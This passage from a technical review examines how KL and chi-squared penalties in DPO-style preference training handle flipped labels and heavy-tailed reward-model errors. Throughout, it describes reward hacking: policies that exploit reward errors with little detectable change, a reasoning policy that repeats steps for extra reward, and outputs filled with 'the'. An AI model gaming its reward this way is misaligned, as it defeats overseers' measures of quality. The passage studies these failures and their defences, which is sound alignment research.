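(1/β) × log(β/t − 1)

This holds for β above 2t. Below that, the gradient is too weak for training to start. The formula peaks when β is about 4.6t and falls at larger values.

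Experiments with Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 preference data roughly matched this shape. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but at the smallest β, 0.0005, the policy stayed close to the reference. Kruzhilov estimated t at about 0.0006. With that value of t, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the difference in log-ratios to about a quarter of its size.

Over much of the usual range, a larger β keeps a DPO policy closer to its reference only because training ends before the policy reaches the solution. Kruzhilov's experiments used plain gradient descent, and common optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect. The experiments did not include flipped labels.

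β also changes how strongly a wrong label pushes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) shows, for a simplified class of policies, that reversing a label changes its gradient by an amount proportional to β, whatever the policy has learned so far. With a larger β, a wrong label pushes harder at first, and the push fades after less movement.

Gao and colleagues took their result as confirmation of the weakness that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had described, but the two findings differ. If β had no effect on the policy, raising it would have left the win rate unchanged, whereas on the summarisation task the win rate fell. This fits better with a penalty that worked and limited how much the model learned from correct labels.

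### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, the squared-error variant of DPO, to give β a real hold on the solution. In its loss, β sets the target:

(log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2β))²

If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a single label therefore gives the recorded winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 62 per cent at β = 1, 73 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99 per cent at β = 0.1. If the label is wrong, the better response is left with 38 per cent, 27 per cent and just under 1 per cent. Under DPO's exact solution, its probability would be zero in all three cases.

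IPO limits the effect of correct labels as well as wrong ones. Given many labels on a pair, its solution is a log-ratio difference of (2q − 1)/(2β), where q is again the recorded preference. Uniform flips multiply 2q − 1 by 1 − 2ε on every pair, so flipping 30 per cent of the labels shrinks IPO's solution by the same factor as multiplying β by 2.5. A developer who knew the flip rate could undo this for all pairs by dividing β by 2.5, whereas no single change to β would do this in DPO. Raising β because the labels are noisy would shrink the solution further.

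In the three-response test, IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. The paper's experiments all use small problems like this one, with three or four possible responses, and leave language models to later work.

### What the penalty contributes

KL regularisation has a statistical benefit when labels are scarce. With five labels on the pair from the first example, most labels would favour the worse response in 22 per cent of datasets. If β is close to zero, the policy gives nearly all its probability to whichever response has the higher estimated reward, so one changed label can reverse its behaviour. With a larger β, the policy responds more gradually to the estimate, so its behaviour varies less from one dataset to the next.

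The penalty also changes how much small errors in the reward matter. Suppose we score a policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and let π* be the policy with the highest score. Any other policy π scores lower by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). For small reward errors, this gap grows with the square of the error. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√n with the number of labels n, so the gap shrinks as 1/n.

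Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove a result of this kind for flipped labels. In their setting the flips are deliberate. To protect annotators' privacy, a random procedure reverses each label with a known probability before the developer sees it. Their method fits a reward model with that probability built into its formula, lowers the reward of responses about which the data are uninformative, and then applies the usual KL solution. The shortfall is at most proportional to

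C / (β (1 − 2ε)² n)

C includes a measure of how well responses from the reference policy cover those of the best policy, the size of the set of possible reward functions, and a factor e^B, where B is the range of the rewards. In the experiments B was 10, which makes that factor about 22,000, so the formula is useful for seeing how the shortfall scales, but not for predicting its size.

The method uses the known flip rate to undo the shrinkage of the margins, and pessimism to handle responses that the data cover poorly. The shortfall shrinks as 1/n because of the KL term, since an earlier analysis without that term in the objective found a shortfall proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n).

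However, a KL penalty does not reduce the amount of extra data that noisy labels require. Under either formula, flipping 30 per cent of the labels multiplies the number needed for a given accuracy by 1/0.4², or 6.25, so 100,000 of these noisy labels give about the same accuracy as 16,000 clean ones.

As β grows, π* itself approaches the reference policy, so a smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean a better policy, even though the β in the denominator seems to favour a stronger penalty. In the one-pair example, without any correction for flips, raising β from 1 to 2 and then to 10 reduces the shortfall from 0.21 to 0.13 and then 0.03, but it also lowers the better response's probability from 66 to 58 and then 52 per cent.

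The guarantee also assumes uniform flips at a known rate, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a reward model that can represent the true reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a fixed dataset. Collecting new labels during training can remove this dependence, but their algorithm for doing so takes too much computation to run.

They tested the fixed-dataset method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 38,821 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The win rate was 53.8 per cent before preference training and 70.4 per cent for DPO without added flips. The privacy settings correspond to these flip rates:

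| Labels flipped | Worth of each label, (1 − 2ε)² | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 0.2% | 53.0% |
| 38% | 6% | 55.4% |
| 12% | 58% | 60.7% |

If these figures cover all 2,313 test pairs, their sampling error is about one point, so only the result in the last row is clearly better than the result without preference training. Wu and colleagues blame the remaining gap to DPO on the flipped labels and on how conservative the method is. They did not run the method on unflipped labels or without the KL term, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

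### Learning from noisy labels in few steps

A different analysis, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026), attributes robustness to flipped labels mainly to stopping training early. It represents prompts as points in two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. Responses are single tokens, and a different token is the better response in each cluster. The main theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss becomes flat once the margin reaches a set size. If the clusters are tight and far apart, there are enough labels, and training is short, the error on new prompts stays close to zero for flip rates almost up to one half.

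Short training helps because the policy starts out identical to the reference, so all margins are zero and every pair has the same weight. The first updates therefore follow the average of the labels, and within each cluster the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. Later, DPO gives more weight to pairs on which the model and the label disagree, and many of those labels are wrong. The theorem applies only to training short enough that the model's dividing line between the clusters stays close to its initial direction.

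In this argument, the KL penalty does not protect the model from flipped labels. For DPO and IPO, the permitted training time is proportional to 1/β², but margins grow at a rate proportional to β², so a larger β brings the model to the same point sooner. The bound on the error does not contain β.

Im and Li count a prediction as correct whenever the margin has the right sign, so a margin of 0.66 counts as much as one of 2.20. Wills and colleagues use a similar measure for DPO and caution that it does not establish that the output is better. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 10 per cent and the worse one 90 per cent. At β = 1, clean labels from the first example would raise the better response to 50 per cent, while labels with 30 per cent flips would raise it to only 18 per cent. Both results count as correct, so the theorem can hold even when noise keeps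 the policy much closer to the reference.

The guarantee also requires many labels. The number grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor that Wu and colleagues found. With the constants in the formal version, it is more than ten million even for perfectly tight clusters.

Im and Li's experiments suggest that the pattern holds with far less data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's sets of statements about a model's own inclinations and flipped up to half of the labels. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on statements about making acausal trades than on statements about removing safety precautions. This difference in accuracy appeared with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The two answers were also more than three times as far apart in the model's internal representations for the acausal-trade statements. Every run used β = 0.1 and two passes through the data, so the experiments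 do not show whether a stronger penalty or shorter training would have preserved more accuracy.

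## When reward errors are rare but very large

In the calculations so far, wrong labels shifted a margin by a point or two. A reward model can also make rare but very large errors, such as scoring a meaningless response far above every good one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large errors are frequent enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in quality. Raising β does not rule out such policies.

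### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly very large values become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every s > 0

e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks similar in the middle but has heavy tails, and a variable drawn from it exceeds 10 about once in 940 draws.

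A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

### A high reward at a low KL cost

Suppose the reference policy's average reward is zero. Choose a gain c and a threshold t larger than c. The new policy gives a total probability of c/t to responses whose reward exceeds t. It multiplies the probabilities of all these responses by the same factor and slightly lowers the probability of everything else. Since each of these responses earns more than t, together they add at least c to the average reward. For large t, the KL divergence is close to

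(c/t) × (log[(c/t) / P(U > t)] − 1)

where U is the learned reward and P(U > t) is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. As t grows, the probability moved shrinks, but the logarithm grows because the responses become rarer. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero. With a normal distribution, it grows with t², so the cost rises.

For rewards that follow the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, c = 1 gives these figures:

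| Threshold t | Reference policy exceeds t | New policy exceeds t | Gain in average reward | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 940 responses | 10% | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 100 | once in 907,000 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | once in 907 million | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | once in 907 billion | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.0017 |

The gain is 1.5 rather than 1 because rewards above t average about 1.5t in this distribution. A figure caption in the paper gives the limit as 1. A larger c gives a larger gain. With c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by 150 with a KL divergence of 0.003.

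A stronger KL penalty only changes which threshold t gives a net gain. At β = 10, the policy with t = 100 gains about 0.7 after the penalty. At β = 100, that policy would lose 6.6, but the policy with t = 10,000 would still gain 1.3. A chi-squared penalty prevents this, because the chi-squared divergence rises from about 91 at t = 100 to about 907 at t = 1,000.

If rewards are normally distributed, the KL divergence limits how much their average can rise. A bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* implies that a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K), where σ is its standard deviation. With the same standard deviation as the t-distribution above, a gain of 1.5 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.375.

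The argument about reward distributions also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. The new policy multiplies the probability of every response with a given reward by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the two policies' response distributions equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true quality and X is the error. They prove that if V is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. So if X makes the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous reward but no real improvement in quality. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieved nothing, not that the model became dangerous. The policy with t = 1,000 behaves almost exactly like the reference policy in 999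 responses out of 1,000.

### Light-tailed errors and independence

A companion theorem gives the opposite result for light-tailed errors. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without bound as β goes to zero.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When the error X is independent of the quality V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out. The policy then favours better responses just as it would if the reward had no error. If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average under the best policy is 1/β, so in this case a stronger penalty (a larger β) only lowers quality.

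Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They also show that a natural weaker assumption isn't enough. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. But a very high reward now almost always comes from a middling response with a lucky error:

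| β | Average quality, independent error | Average quality, counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.89 |

As β falls further, quality approaches 1 instead of growing without bound. The paper describes selection above a reward threshold rather than a KL penalty. It prints the limit as 0, but the limit is 1 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to explain overoptimisation in OpenAI's earlier experiments, because the reward models in their own tests looked light-tailed.

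*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies selection by a flawed measure whose error is correlated with the goal. The goal can still keep rising as selection gets stricter, provided the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In one heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low, the goal falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the harm depends on more than how heavy the tail is.

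In an earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider measures whose errors have heavy tails. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, choosing fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. A reward model that agrees with people on typical responses may therefore still be a poor guide to the best ones.

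### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result on Llama's text matters more because no developer would use random tokens as a reference policy.

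Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the team also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring ones it found had modest rewards and were extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced the top sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The theorem describes the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence, although a better search might find worse errors. These tests also measured the whole reward rather than the error in it, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

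Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit flaws in a current reward model, the rewards under a KL penalty had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Rewards that look light-tailed on the reference policy's responses can evidently become heavier-tailed once a policy searches for errors.

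The same team also made a reward heavy-tailed on purpose by raising its size to a power while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 1 stays at 1, while 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561. When the power was 6 or more, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training with a KL penalty at β = 1. Reward models are usually tested on how accurately they pick the winner of a comparison, which would not reveal this problem because every winner stays the same.

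### Whether training finds these policies

The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality could still improve.

The bad policies with the smallest KL penalty are also the hardest to discover. In the Student t example, a run that samples a million responses from the reference policy would probably see about one reward above 100, but would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one above 1,000. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the team's forum post on the result, objected that developers could spot such extreme rewards as outliers during training. The post had called it impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult".

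Training does find large errors that are easy to reach. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues treated a reward model's score as true quality and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". They trained a one-billion-parameter model using PPO, automatically adjusting the KL weight to target a divergence of 0.5. The learned reward passed one billion, and the responses filled with "the". Anyone reading the output would have noticed this failure, unlike the hidden failure the theorem allows.

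They also simulated choosing the highest-reward response out of N, with N up to 65,536. In most of these tests, quality varied twice as much as the error. When the error was normally distributed, the chosen response's quality kept rising with N. In five of six cases with a lognormal or Student t error, quality began to decline at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. An error that matters little among ordinary responses can therefore outweigh quality among the few with the highest rewards.

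### Bounded and clipped rewards

Capping the reward for each response blocks the construction. With a cap of 10 in the Student t example, the policy with t = 100 gains about 0.1 instead of 1.5, and the one with t = 1,000 gains about 0.01. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping only the average reward doesn't solve the problem, because one extreme response can still raise the average to the cap with almost no increase in KL divergence.

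Some large rewards are correct, however, and clipping them can make the reward wrong. A trading agent with clipped rewards may get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. This matters less when the size of the score has no meaning of its own, as with many reward models for chat.

The form of the limit also makes a difference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several ways of transforming the reward. Their own method uses σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response. A response 5 points ahead gets 0.993, and one 1,000 points ahead gets practically 1, so an enormous error earns almost nothing extra. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model to the model before PPO, with a correction for length:

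| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its range follows the running mean, so the upper limit rises along with the rewards.

In the same setting, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the win rate, so a stronger penalty did help against errors the policy was exploiting. Fu and colleagues had removed noisy examples from the data, so this is not evidence about flipped labels. They also attribute much of the benefit of bounded rewards to steadier training of PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic.

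Developers also cap rewards when training models to reason. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a policy that repeated itself to collect more reward for individual reasoning steps. The remedy was to cap each step's reward at a threshold and then subtract the threshold. Most steps then earned zero and poor ones earned a negative reward, so adding steps could not increase the total.

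### Whether flipped labels cause such errors

The theorem concerns errors in the reward, whatever their source. No published work appears to show that flipped preference labels make those errors heavy-tailed.

The closest result concerns responses that are rarely compared in the data. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, a fully fitted reward model gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first response. Flipping 30 per cent of labels at random would raise the probability of this error to 0.41, but it wouldn't make the error larger, since one label can already produce an infinite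 margin.

This is not quite a heavy tail. Developers rarely fit a reward model so completely, and a heavy tail would also require errors of many sizes across the reference policy's responses, with errors becoming only slowly rarer as they get larger.

When each pair has many labels, uniform label flips limit the fitted margins. Any very large reward errors would then have to come from somewhere else, such as responses unlike anything in the data.

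Experiments with noisy labels give no clear sign of heavy tails either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. The gains in gold reward matched those expected from choosing among normally distributed values, with or without label noise. The noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, so flipping every label with the same probability could give different results.

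Theory offers little help if the errors are heavy-tailed. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularised learning with a flawed reward model, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

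## Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. A policy that makes a rare response a million times more likely therefore incurs a penalty of only about 14 each time it gives that response. A chi-squared penalty grows with the factor itself. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this penalty in χPO, a variant of DPO that changes one line of code and has a proven guarantee against overoptimisation. The guarantee deals with responses missing from the data and assumes that the labels themselves follow the preference model.

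### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

Let z be the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), so that z = 10 means that fine-tuning has made a response ten times as likely. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as

D = ½ × average of (z − 1)² over the reference policy's responses

Many textbooks omit the ½. The figures of 91 and 907 given earlier for the Student t example were also calculated without it, and become 45 and 453 under this definition.

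Coverage, a closely related quantity, is the average of z over the new policy's responses and equals 1 + 2D. Lower coverage means that data sampled from the reference policy better represent what the new policy does. A policy that always gives the same response has a coverage of 2 if the reference policy gives that response half the time, and 20 if it does so 5 per cent of the time. Any particular long response is extremely improbable under a language model, so only policies that spread their probability over many responses have moderate coverage. For example, drawing eight responses from the reference policy and returning the best one gives a coverage of about 4.3.

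Coverage matters because it limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the learned reward. Let e be the error on a response, ē its average under the reference policy and s its standard deviation there. Moving to the new policy changes the average error by the reference policy's average of (z − 1)(e − ē). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (z − 1)² multiplied by the square root of the average of (e − ē)². Therefore

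reward gained from error ≤ s√(2D)

KL divergence gives a bound of the same form when errors are normally distributed. The chi-squared bound holds for any error with a finite variance, including the heavy-tailed error in the Student t example, whose variance is 3. There, the policies that gained 1.5 in reward at an ever smaller KL cost have an ever larger chi-squared cost:

| Threshold t | KL cost | Chi-squared cost |
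|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 453 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | about 4,500 |

A larger β also reliably lowers the limit on how much reward gained from error a policy can keep after the chi-squared penalty βD is subtracted. That limit is s²/(2β), or 0.15 in this example at β = 10. With a KL penalty of the same weight, the policy with t = 100 kept 0.7, and there is no upper limit on what other policies could keep.

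The bound is useful only if the variance is moderate. An error of 1,000 points on one response in a million contributes as much to the standard deviation as an error of one point on every response, but an error of a million points on that one response would contribute 1,000 times as much. If the variance were infinite, as for a t-distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, the chi-squared penalty would also fall towards zero as t grew.

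### From log z to z + log z

In DPO, the reward implied by the policy is β log z plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where z is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. More generally, a response's reward at the optimal policy equals β times the slope of the penalty at that response's z, plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. The chi-squared penalty has slope z − 1, so the reward would be βz plus a constant.

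A pure chi-squared penalty has a drawback, however. Its best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards then cannot be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues avoid this by adding the KL penalty back, with the same weight β. Since log z goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero, no response's probability reaches zero, and the reward becomes

r = β(z + log z) + constant

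Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the χPO loss:

−log σ( β[φ(z of chosen) − φ(z of rejected)] ), where φ(z) = z + log z

This is DPO when φ(z) = log z. χPO also clips the implied margin to the range [−2R, 2R], where true rewards range from 0 to R. The weight on the KL part matters little in theory, because the guarantee is the same for any positive weight up to β.

The extra z limits how far a response's probability can rise. The average of z under the reference policy is 1, so at least one response has z ≤ 1 and therefore φ(z) ≤ 1. No response's reward exceeds that one's by more than R, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for every response. Wherever z is above 1, log z is positive, so z itself is below 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1:

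| β | Largest increase under KL | Under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 11 times |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 21 times |

The chi-squared penalty gives no similar protection against falls in probability. Under both penalties, a response's probability can shrink by a factor of roughly exp(R/β), so a good response that the learned reward ranks last can still end up with almost none.

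### A bad response that the data never mention

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible answers. In the version with ten labelled pairs, the reference policy gives a decent answer 50 per cent of the time, a poor one 40 per cent, an excellent one 5 per cent and a worthless one 5 per cent. The reward model can represent only the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of the excellent and worthless answers.

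About 12 per cent of datasets of this size contain neither rare answer. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.2, the best policies for the wrong reward function are:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 70% |
| Poor, common | 0 | 0 | 40% | 3% | 13% |
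| Excellent, rare | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Worthless, rare | 0 | 1 | 5% | 53% | 15.5% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.22** | **0.36** |

With the KL penalty, fine-tuning makes the policy worse than the reference and makes both answers in the data less likely, including the one the labels favour. Developers have often seen DPO do the same to chosen and rejected responses. The mixed penalty makes the decent answer more likely and leaves the policy better than the reference.

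A stronger KL penalty would help in this case. The best choice, a β of about 0.56, gives an average true reward of 0.34, while the mixed penalty reaches 0.37 at β = 0.15. The gap is small with ten pairs. In a version with two prompts, however, Huang and colleagues show that it widens as the dataset grows and the rare answers become rarer. Under KL, whatever the β, the shortfall in reward compared with always giving the decent answer shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs. Under χPO it shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 pairs would halve 1/log n and divide 1/√n by ten.

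The example is a worst case, since it assumes that training picks the wrong reward function whenever the two are tied. But all the labels in it are correct, so the harm comes entirely from the information they leave out.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let π* be any policy that a developer would like to match, and C its coverage. With a suitable β, the average true reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π* by at most an amount proportional to

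V e^(2R) √(C log(N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of policies the model can represent, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and V is the largest margin any of those policies implies. If C is four times as large, matching π* takes four times as many labels. DPO's shortfall depends instead on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model can represent, even when they cover π* well.

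The proof combines the Cauchy–Schwarz bound with the penalty. A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses has a small average error on those responses, but its error on another policy's responses can be up to √C times as large. The penalty grows with C, so it offsets the extra reward that a policy might earn from this error. This is a form of pessimism, which reward ensembles apply by using disagreement between several reward models instead.

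Increasing β raises a term in the bound proportional to βC, because the penalty also holds the policy back from π*, while decreasing it raises a term proportional to 1/(βn), because the penalty no longer covers the error in the reward. The best β depends on C, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose β from the data. Setting β proportional to 1/√n works for every π* at once, but the bound then contains C instead of √C.

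The factor e^(2R) grows from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5, so this formula too shows only how the shortfall scales. The theorem also assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. Most importantly here, it assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.

That last assumption is hard to weaken. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences need not come from a reward, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the target policy. They construct two problems that differ only in the true preferences, and show that every method does badly on at least one of them, however much data it has.

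### Tests on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation task, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries for 512 prompts against those in the dataset. The win rates are averages over three training runs, with standard errors:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
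| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO did about equally well at their best settings, but χPO was less sensitive to bad ones. With β = 0.005, DPO's output became almost useless, while χPO still won about half of its comparisons. Some overoptimisation remained with χPO, whose win rate at β = 0.05 fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes.

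The comparison partly reflects a stronger penalty, because at the same β, χPO adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL penalty. χPO's policy also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. Huang and colleagues did not run DPO with a β above 0.05, so the results do not show whether a larger β would have prevented the poor results in the longer DPO runs. They also tried several forms of χPO's penalty at each β, but DPO had no equivalent option to vary.

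Most of these runs apparently did not use the full chi-squared penalty either. The ratio z can become large enough to make training unstable, and the published settings imply that only the two-pass run at β = 0.05 used z itself. The others replaced it with z^(1/4), which corresponds to a divergence between KL and chi-squared. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this replacement raises the limit on how much a response's probability can grow from a factor of 21 to about 194,000, still far below the 485 million allowed by KL. Huang and colleagues expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but the experiments are a weaker test of the theorem than they first appear.

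### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler way to stop DPO from moving probability to responses outside the data is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss, which rewards the policy for reproducing good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add the following term to the DPO loss:

ηβ × average of −log π(baseline response)

In their experiments, the baseline responses are the chosen responses in the preference data and η is 0.005.

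This loss comes from a game in which the developer looks for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model. The reward model must fit the labels reasonably well, but otherwise gives the policy as little reward as possible compared with the baseline. It therefore gives low reward to responses that look good only because the data contain little information about them. Solving the game directly is impractical for language models. Reversing the order, so that the reward model is chosen first and the policy is optimised for it, reduces the problem to DPO plus the supervised loss.

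Liu and colleagues also argue that adjusting β cannot replace the supervised term. Changing β alters how strongly each labelled pair pulls on the policy but not the direction of the pull, whereas the supervised term adds a pull towards the baseline responses. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label marking a as preferred to b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, and the supervised term breaks this tie in favour of a.

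If that label were flipped, the supervised term would put all the probability on b, which is better than c but worse than a. The term therefore keeps the policy on responses that appear in the data, but it also reinforces any mistake about which of them is better.

The two teams disagree about reversing the order of the game. Both orders give the same policy if the set of possible reward models is convex, which roughly means that the average of any two reward models is also in the set. Linear reward models have this property, but Huang and colleagues point out that neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. They prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss cannot match χPO's guarantee.

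Their four-response example shows why. The two rare answers are equally likely under the reference policy, so the supervised loss is the same for the true reward function and the swapped one. The loss does not break the tie, and the policy can still give the worthless answer 53 per cent of the time. If the reward model could also represent the average of the two functions, the supervised loss would favour that average. The policy would then give the worthless answer only 8 per cent of the time, and the average true reward would be 0.47, higher than with the mixed penalty.

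A large network can represent far more than two reward functions, so it may come close enough to such averages for the supervised loss to work. Huang and colleagues' proof rules out a general guarantee, but the method could still work in practice. Liu and colleagues tested it on two models with about seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 rated its responses better than DPO's in 56 per cent of comparisons for one model and 54 per cent for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a sampling error of about four percentage points. On MT-Bench, the method scored 7.38 against DPO's 7.28 for one model and 7.92 against 7.69 for the other. These gains are small, but all four favour the method, and the extra loss is easy to add.

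### Penalties on the states an agent visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty from a different starting point. They assume only that the learned or hand-written reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which plays the role of the reference policy. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

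true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [learned gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(2D)]

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the learned reward that is uncorrelated with the true reward. If ρ is 0.8 and D is 0.5, any policy that raises the learned reward by more than 0.6 standard deviations must also raise the true reward. If ρ is 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.14. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a policy, and checking the condition requires an estimate of ρ.

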